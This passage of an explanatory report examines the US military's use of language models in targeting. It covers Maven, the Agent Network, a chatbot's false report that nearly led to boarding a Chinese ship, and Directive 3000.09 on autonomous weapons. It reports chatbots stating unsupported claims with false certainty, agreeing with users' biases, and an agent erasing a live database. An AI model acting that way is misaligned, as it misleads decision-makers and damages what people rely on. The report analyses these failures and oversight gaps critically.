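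Most of these accounts can be true together. The Post attributed the targets to Maven "powered by Claude", which does not show which part of the system did what. The coordinates almost certainly came from sensors and databases, because a language model cannot measure where a truck is. But staff could easily ask a language model to rank targets, for instance by typing "put these forty radar sites in order of importance to the enemy's air defence". Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Claude probably helped filter and rank candidates that other parts of Maven had found, though no public document confirms it.

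For an officer who has ten missiles, a list of forty sites ranked by importance is very close to a "targeting recommendation", though whether it counts as one depends partly on how the term is defined.

Carchidi's claim that Maven could run without Claude has held up well, since the Pentagon has moved all of Maven's work to other models. The replacements are also language models, so the change shows only that Maven did not need Anthropic's.

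He also objects to calling Maven an "AI targeting system", because only some of its parts are AI. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, making the related point that targeting is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". They are right that much of Maven is databases, maps and forms. But Palantir itself lists target management, image detection and generative AI among Maven's six basic capabilities, so the label is defensible.

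Some later accounts have enlarged Claude's role. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours, and they link to the Post. In the passages that other outlets reprinted, the Post reported that 1,000 targets were struck in that time and that Maven suggested "hundreds" during planning.

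### Speed, staffing and accuracy

The best-known measurement of Maven's efficiency predates Claude's use in the system. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Troops practised finding, choosing and firing at targets, first in simulations and later with live rounds. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. She reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war that began in 2003.

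The research ended nine months before Claude reached AIP, so the credit belongs to image recognition and shared software, not to Anthropic's model. The comparison is also between an exercise and a real war. Probasco mainly studied how the Army bought and developed the software, and she does not explain how anyone established that the two cells performed equally well.

Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to look at a picture and read a short summary, but not to read the reports it is based on.

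Probasco gives no percentage for detection accuracy, but she describes how soldiers responded when it fell. They noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. This is good evidence that people can control such software when its mistakes are visible. When a summary leaves out a report, however, operators have no such sign that something is wrong.

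In a newer exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, a rocket artillery unit received target data through Maven while it practised loading a launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it, according to a December 2025 article on the Pentagon's website.

The most specific figure for language models comes from an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book who, according to CSIS, said that they increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a day from the same book, which may be the same claim in another form, since it is five times 1,000. Neither figure comes with a published method, and a count of targets processed does not measure how many the staff identified correctly. CSIS bases its conclusion that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" on users' ability to check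 the labels, not on a test of whether they catch the errors.

Newer figures mostly measure use. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the air campaign against Iran, and that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes in and produces. Based on Palantir's claims about growth, CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. That would put the peak at 250,000 tokens per user in a day, as many as a heavy civilian user might use to write code. Few people could type or read that much in a day, which suggests that software was feeding documents to the models in bulk.

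Stanley said in September 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One. He did not give an error rate.

Two critics, Kane and Chaudhry, cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. These results do not fit Maven well. The questions check what a model has retained from its training, while an analyst in Maven supplies the documents, which usually reduces hallucination. Maven also uses newer models. The rate of unsupported claims in Maven's summaries is probably much lower than 27 percent, but no figure is public.

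### The agent network of June 2026

The software in the reconstructed query runs only when the analyst asks a question, but the Pentagon now wants software that starts on its own. On 25 June 2026 it announced the launch of Agent Network, one of the seven projects in Hegseth's January strategy. AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology.

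An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search. The model writes a request for one of the tools, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A mistake in an early step can make every later step wrong. If each of eight steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, and nothing catches the failures, the chain succeeds only about 66 percent of the time. Good designs include steps that check earlier ones, so real systems may do better.

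Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) describes a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token. Some problems require more operations than that, so the model cannot solve them reliably, however well its developers train it. This limits a model that works alone more than an agent, which can pass a hard calculation to ordinary software. The limit may affect coordinating a hundred strikes, but not summarising forty reports.

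Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent erased a live database, and said that agents need logs and a human responsible for the decision. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, said that many offices are letting staff build their own agents and that it is hard to track how each one performs. The official said that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

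For threat identification, the most worrying errors may come from small settings that nobody revisits. In the reconstructed query, the analyst typed the 48-hour limit and so knew about it, and it affected only one answer. If someone builds the same limit into an agent, it will affect every alert the agent produces, and the commander who reads the options may never learn that it exists.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network, like its other AI, does not select or strike targets on its own. But agents could still determine which three of several hundred objects a commander considers. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing but has published no results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects and had not reported on their status. The June announcement describes most of Agent Network's benefits in the future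 tense, so commanders may not yet be using much of it.

### The models that replaced Claude

Palantir says customers can change the language model behind its tools. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that its products would probably work with models other than Anthropic's in future. Changing models takes longer on classified networks. Emil Michael said that connecting a model to such systems requires "a lot of work", according to CSIS, and that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model.

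Evidence that xAI's Grok had been added to Maven came from a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP brought against xAI over gas turbines powering one of its data centres. The Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case on 15 June 2026, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). Stanley supported the request with a sworn statement that Grok was already in use within Maven, according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The government called Grok one of only three models suitable for critical operations on secret and top secret networks, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. A sworn statement is better evidence than a remark at a conference, but the government was trying to protect xAI's power supply, so it had a reason to stress how much the military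 needed Grok.

According to E&E News, the government said that the military used Grok during the campaign against Iran. But Pigman wrote on 4 April, near the end of the 38-day air campaign, that Claude was still providing Maven's language features. The military may have added Grok to Maven in the last days of the campaign, or used it outside Maven.

By September, ChatGPT was in use in Maven alongside Grok, on Michael's account.

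An analyst's screen may look much the same after such a change. A function built in Maven Logic for Claude may now send the same instructions to Grok, which could put the forty radar sites in a different order or leave a different report out of the summary. Testers could detect this by running the old and new models on the same past cases. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon has the capacity for such tests, because it went from one vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without adding enough staff and facilities to evaluate them.

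## How a false AI-assisted report nearly led to boarding a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but the claim was wrong and had come from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on unnamed sources, four of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. About a dozen other outlets retold the story within days, apparently without finding witnesses of their own, so all these articles amount to one piece of evidence.

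### The sequence of events

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees units such as the Navy SEALs, and asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a summary of CNN's account, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to the military.

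Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called it off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

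One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". Officials could check whether the report was false, but the remark about war is a guess about how China would have responded, and an older case suggests some caution about it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US warships shadowed it for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no war. An armed boarding during a war with Iran would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in port, though it is hard to say how much more.

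### What remains unknown

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reprints a former senior official's comment to CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the chatbot was GenAI.mil, but that site is allowed to hold only unclassified information, and this chatbot worked with classified intercepts. Unless the analyst broke the security rules, the tool was probably on a classified network. Claude was the only commercial model on such networks early in 2026, but the Pentagon signed up other vendors between February and May. CNN's sources dated the incident only to spring,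 so the date does not identify the model. The Pentagon wanted these vendors' technology partly to "streamline data synthesis", according to the July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, and combining a manifest with intercepts and open sources is that kind of task.

Most accounts say that the chatbot combined the documents, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave it documents that were already combined. An analyst who picks the documents knows what the answer is based on and can list the sources for a colleague. If a search program picked them, the analyst may never have seen the intercept that caused the model's error.

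CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have mistaken a harmless cargo such as animal feed for weapons parts, or it may have misjudged industrial equipment that a nuclear program could use, which a specialist might have done too. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear what checks anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

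Blame for the misidentification is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst, while most outlets attribute it to the chatbot. According to CNN, the chatbot wrote the false statement and the analyst sent it out under the command's name, so both descriptions are fair.

### Why the model's answer could sound certain

A cargo manifest is poor evidence of what a shipment is for. Suppose a chatbot is given a manifest that lists "vacuum pumps, 40 units" for an engineering firm, a web article explaining that uranium enrichment needs such pumps, and an intercept in which someone at the firm asks for an urgent delivery. The chatbot writes: "The cargo consists of vacuum pumps for a uranium enrichment program." The pumps are in the manifest, but food-packaging plants use vacuum pumps too, and none of the three documents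 shows what these are for.

The model writes this because it produces likely text. In its training data, passages that mention vacuum pumps, intercepted messages and the Middle East together are often about nuclear smuggling, so a sentence about enrichment is a likely continuation. Food-packaging plants probably appear less often in such passages. The wording of the sentence doesn't show whether the model gave "enrichment" a much higher probability than the alternatives or only a slightly higher one.

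Training can make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares a model to a student taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.6 points (0.2 minus 0.8), and "I don't know" would be the better answer. A false alarm about a Chinese ship does far more harm than a blank answer, so an intelligence model should be trained with the second kind of scoring. It is not known whether the analyst's chatbot had any such training.

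The analyst's question may also have mattered, though CNN's sources did not report what the analyst typed. Language models tend to agree with their users too readily, according to an analysis of national security uses reposted by Ubiratã Online, and so might reinforce an intelligence analyst's existing bias. A February 2026 Princeton paper described by Defense One found that this agreeableness gives users false confidence. Someone who asks "could this shipment support a nuclear program?" about forty pumps will probably get a yes, because the pumps could be used that way. Asking "what are the three most likely uses of this shipment?" would at least bring up the packaging plant.

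Language models make things up less often when they are given documents to work from, but they still do it. The simplest test is to have a model summarize documents and count the summaries that contain something the document does not support. Vectara, which sells search software, does this for its *Hallucination Leaderboard*. In November 2025 it switched to longer and harder documents, and several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made unsupported statements in more than 10 percent of their summaries. The exact figures deserve some caution because another program marks the summaries and Vectara sells products meant to solve the problem.

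Legal research is closer to what the analyst did, because the software also has to find the documents. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 questions to commercial tools that search a legal database and write an answer with citations. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases. These included answers citing a real document that did not support the claim, as in the pump example. The researchers tested products from 2024, and today's tools are probably better.

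Neither test used intercepts or manifests, and no figures have been published for classified work. According to Israel National News, one of CNN's sources said only that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread.

### How the standard format hid the source

The chatbot's first answer appeared in a chat window below the question that prompted it, so anyone who saw it there would have known where it came from and to be careful. After the second use of AI, the same claim appeared in a standard intelligence report, a kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes.

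Reformatting can also change the content. Suppose the first answer had been "the pumps may be suitable for enrichment". A report template has lines for a title and a key judgment, which are usually short and firm, so a model filling them in may well write "Ship carrying enrichment components". That sentence drops the word "may" and no longer separates what the manifest lists from what the model inferred from it. It is not known whether the real report lost a caveat in this way.

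The US intelligence community has rules against this loss. *Intelligence Community Directive 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists nine standards for analysis, four of which apply directly to this case. The right-hand column shows how each of the four applies to the invented pumps.

| What the directive asks of an analyst | What the report on the pumps would have to say |
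|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of the sources | The link to enrichment comes from a chatbot, which used one intercept and one web article |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Enrichment is unlikely, and nobody has seen inside the containers |
| Separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments | The manifest lists pumps; their purpose is an inference |
| Consider alternatives | The pumps may be for a food-packaging plant |

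The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words of probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. A commander who reads "likely" should therefore expect such judgments to be wrong at least one time in five. A companion directive, number 206, requires source references so that readers can consult the originals.

An analyst who applied these rules to a chatbot's answer would have had to open the intercept and the web article, and would probably have noticed that neither mentioned a weapons program. Asking the model to apply the directive isn't enough, because a model can write "likely" or "moderate confidence" in the correct place without estimating anything, which would make the report look even more trustworthy. It is also unclear whether the directive applied here, because it governs finished analysis, and a wartime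 command also sends out quick reports that may follow looser rules.

The standards grew out of a mistake that people made without a chatbot. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were for enriching uranium, when they were actually for ordinary rockets. Congress ordered common analytic standards two years later. The analysts were experienced and had months to work on the question, but they also mistook industrial goods for nuclear components. However, specialists at the Energy Department disagreed, and the written assessment recorded their dissent. As far as is known, readers of the ship report had no such warning.

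### Why most alarms about rare cargo are false

As with the missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles, most alarms about nuclear cargo would be false, even from a more accurate tool. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software screens the manifests of 10,000 ships, five of which really carry weapons components. It catches 99 percent of those five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,995. It will flag about 105 ships, and about 100 of them will be innocent. Under 5 percent of the flags are right, although most people would call the tool "99 percent accurate". For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent ship in 2,000.

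A second check helps much more if it is independent. Suppose a cargo specialist reviews the 105 flagged ships using other evidence and makes errors at the same rates as the software. About six ships will remain flagged, five of them correctly, so 83 percent of the alarms that pass both checks will be right. A second pass by the same chatbot would not have this effect, since it would probably repeat its own mistake, and using AI to reformat the finding does not check it.

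The analyst was probably not screening thousands of manifests, which changes the calculation. If other intelligence had already suggested a 10 percent chance that this ship was carrying weapons parts, a flag from the same tool would raise the chance to about 92 percent, and an interception might look reasonable. But that figure holds only if the earlier suspicion came from different evidence. If it came from the intercept that the chatbot had also read, the military would be counting the intercept twice.

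An officer who receives the report therefore needs to know whether the ship was under suspicion before the chatbot was used, and why. Much of the practical value of the sourcing rules is that they provide this information, because a 5 percent case and a 92 percent case can look identical in a report without sources.

### Two readings of the close call

One reassuring interpretation is that the system worked, because people looked at the evidence before anyone boarded the ship, saw that it was bad and stopped. The Maritime Executive concludes that, because officials caught the mistake in time, it was "merely a misuse of resources". The error also had an ordinary cause. An analyst used a general chatbot for a task it was not built for and passed on the answer unchecked. Intelligence agencies have known about this weakness for years. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative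 AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports their view that the technology should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". If that is the whole problem, better training and firmer supervision should fix most of it.

On the worrying reading, the check may have happened by luck. It came when aircraft were already flying, and no account mentions a rule that required someone to examine the intelligence at that point or explains what made officials do it. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that no single standard exists for verifying what the tools produce. Some officials said that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. One source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and several thought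 that younger analysts trusted the tools too readily, a form of automation bias.

Both readings fit the facts, but the second explains more of them. Before the last check, the report had involved an analyst, the officers who received it, and those who planned the operation and sent up the aircraft. Any of them could have asked where the claim came from, but as far as is known, nobody did until the end. Someone could have opened the cited documents before the report went out, which would presumably have taken minutes. The operation was stopped because someone looked at the evidence. Approval from another officer relying on the same polished report would have let it go ahead.

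The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes optional vetting of targets for strikes, but this vetting may not have covered the ship at all, because a boarding is not a strike. A boarding does have a safeguard that a strike lacks, since the people who carry it out can open the containers and discover a mistake.

The case is also weak evidence of how often such errors happen. The public knows about this one because officials caught it and several people talked. Reporters may never hear about false alarms over less dramatic cargo. Missed threats are even harder to find. If a chatbot had described real weapons parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off, nobody would have reread the intercepts, and the ship would have sailed on, as this one did.

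### The official response

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. After publication, an official told The Daily Beast, in a statement quoted in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the military assesses "hundreds of potential threats" on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The official added that the Pentagon "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but did not describe that verification and neither confirmed nor denied the incident. The lack of detail about verification matters more because the military assesses so many threats. If it assessed 300 a day and AI introduced a serious error into 1 percent of the reports, someone would have to catch three such errors every day.

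Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to ask for investigations by the inspectors general, who are internal government watchdogs. The senators want the inspectors general to have unrestricted access and to publish more of what they find, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter pairs the ship with the strike at Minab in Iran, where a US missile hit a school, but the two errors may have different causes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans for that strike. CNN's sources say the error about the ship began with a chatbot's answer.

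The senators argue that professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none has kept out human errors. A more modest rule could require analysts to mark every claim that an AI tool produced, and require a second person to open the sources before forces move. The Pentagon's AI principles already call for traceable systems, as Schuler notes, but they don't specify what an analyst should write in a report. By early October 2026, neither the Pentagon nor Clayton's office appeared to have announced a new rule on AI in intelligence reports.

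An inspector general could answer several open questions, such as which chatbot the analyst used and what prompted the last-minute check, but many of the findings would probably be classified.

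## What US rules require of the human

The Pentagon's main written policy on machines that use force is Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons, so it did not apply to the chatbot whose false report nearly led troops to board a Chinese ship. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles and a flow chart for officials, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the core stayed the same.

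The directive does not require a human in the loop, someone who selects each target before a weapon attacks it, although many people believe it does. It does not use the phrase. It sets conditions for a weapon's design, requires tests, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. A weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own can meet all of these requirements.

### The classes of weapon

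The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A weapon that selects targets itself once activated is autonomous. If the operator can step in and end an attack, the weapon is "operator-supervised" but still counts as autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The operator only has to decide which targets to engage.

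A target group has to be a particular one, such as a single formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model. An officer can therefore select "the four launchers on this road", but sending drones against "any launcher in the district" leaves the selection to the drones. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a human has still selected them.

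Because the definition depends on intended use, the same machine can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets, and the company has marketed them as needing an operator only to supervise them. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. On his account, a drone that could plausibly work as an autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one. The directive forbids commanders to switch such a weapon to autonomous attacks without specific approval.

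### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons in both classes must be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it defines basic terms such as "operator" and "failure". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

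The standard concerns what a weapon's design allows. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and kind of target, and then make no further decisions.

Other provisions make the standard more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the weapon's data sources. The people who order or carry out an attack must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

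A commander might send a drone to hunt for missile launchers for two hours in a square of countryside ten kilometres wide. If the drone strays outside the square, it must stop or get an operator's input. Inside the square, nobody has to look at a truck before the drone hits it. The commander judges the square as a whole, considering, for example, how many crane lorries are likely to be there and how often the drone mistakes one for a launcher. Whether that is an "appropriate level" of human judgment depends on facts about the drone and the area that the directive cannot provide.

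The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. If the drone in the square hits a crane lorry, that is clearly an unintended engagement. It is less clear whether the term applies when an officer reads a mistaken summary and fires a missile at the same lorry. The officer meant to destroy a launcher, but the missile hit the vehicle the officer selected, so no test of the missile would have revealed the problem.

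### Testing and the senior review

Testers must thoroughly check the hardware and software of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, then try the weapons in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to them. They must also test any changes developers make after the first round of operational tests, to make sure the changes haven't weakened critical safety features. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

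Most autonomous weapons also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, whether it takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check the test results, the training and the plans for monitoring the weapon in use. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially.

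Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming.

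Weapons other than semi-autonomous ones can be exempt only when they act against equipment, not people. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision would normally be exempt.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to publish it. A waiver covers only the review, so the duty to test remains.

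It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The military may have proposed few weapons that needed a review, or its programs may have stayed within the exemptions. Human Rights Watch also asks who decides whether a weapon needs a review. Under the directive, the military service or agency responsible for a weapon submits it for approval. A working group of officials can advise on whether the weapon needs approval, but only if asked.

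### A drone, a missile and a language model

The truck that might be a missile launcher shows how differently the directive treats three pieces of technology.

| Technology | Class under the directive | Senior review | Testing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone searches a district and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice, unless waived | Yes |
| A guided missile flies to a truck that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes |
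| A language model ranks ten trucks and an officer picks one | Probably not a weapon system | No | None under this directive |

The drone would need a review even if an officer watched it and could stop it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

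The missile may search for its target near the end of its flight. In that case, its crew must use tactics that will probably leave only the chosen target in view when the sensor switches on. If the crane lorry is parked ten metres from the launcher, the missile may still pick the wrong vehicle.

The language model does not need a senior review, for two reasons. First, the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that produces a ranked list does not release anything. Second, even if the Maven Smart System, the missile and the crew together form one weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review. A lawyer could reasonably argue that they do form one system, since the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment, services and personnel as part of a weapon system. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets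 software identify possible targets and point them out while an operator makes the selection.

The lawyer's argument would still be useful, because it would make the testing duties apply. The Pentagon would have to test the language model in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who plants misleading evidence. It would have to test again if it replaced Claude with ChatGPT or Grok. Staff would have to be able to audit the model's sources, and the services would have to certify that operators had learned its limits. These duties would probably help an officer who relies on a summary more than a review by three senior officials would.

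CSIS proposes treating targeting software that acts alone as a weapon system. The senior review would then cover an AI agent that chooses a truck and sends a drone to attack it, but not software that ranks targets and leaves the decision to an officer. A simpler amendment could extend the testing and training duties to any software that nominates or ranks targets, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

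The directive's glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". By the time an officer opens the list, the model has already put one truck at the top and written a paragraph identifying it as a launcher, so much of the identification has already happened. The directive doesn't specify how much an operator must know about a target for their choice of it to count as target selection.

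The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of 2020, which the directive repeats, apply more widely and would cover the ranked list. One principle is that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for them. A general chatbot that answers whatever an analyst types does not easily fit that description. But unlike with the drone, no senior official has to certify that a tool meets these principles before an analyst uses it.

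### The argument over flexible wording

The people who wrote the policy generally defend its flexibility. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive and later published an annotated version of the new text (Scharre 2023). Michael Horowitz headed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when it revised the directive.

The best argument for flexible wording comes from missile defence. Suppose twenty missiles approach a ship at 300 metres a second and its radar picks them up 15 kilometres away. The crew has 50 seconds, or two and a half seconds for each missile. If the rules required a sailor to approve every shot, the sailor would either press the button without thinking or fail to press it in time. More judgment goes into the captain's earlier decision to switch the system on, after checking that no airliners are nearby. Requiring a human decision for each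 target could therefore reduce the amount of human judgment behind the ship's use of force.

This argument is convincing for weapons that shoot at missiles over open sea. It is weaker for a planned strike on a parked truck, when people may have time to read the original reports. Flexible wording should, in principle, lead to a stricter standard in that case, but the directive does not require any particular amount of checking.

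Horowitz gave a similar reason for leaving cyber weapons out of the directive. He told reporters that several other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That is a good reason to leave something out if the other policies are adequate. For language models that help choose targets, the Pentagon has the ethical principles and its general targeting rules, but it has published nothing as detailed as the directive.

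Human Rights Watch calls the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". The organisation's most practical complaint is about secrecy. Officials define a phrase like "appropriate levels" by applying it, as courts do with "reasonable care", but the Pentagon, unlike the courts, does not publish its reviews. If it released even short, redacted summaries, outsiders could see whether officials had ever found a weapon's level of human judgment too low.

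The wording is defensible on its own, but much less so when nobody outside the Pentagon can see how it works in practice.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption.

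The Pentagon had until 3 September to update the directive. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it, since the memorandum requires it to issue one but does not require it to make the text public. Congress should still be told of any change to the directive, because the defence act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

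NSPM-11 gives some hints about the new version of the directive. The White House wants it to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and to fit the rest of the memorandum, which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a person on the loop, who watches it and can stop it, would meet that definition even if the person approved no targets.

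The memorandum also makes commanders responsible for ensuring that their organisations meet obligations that appear from context to concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It sets no separate standard for how much a person must know or decide before an attack. It criticises competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but does not explain what that oversight would involve.

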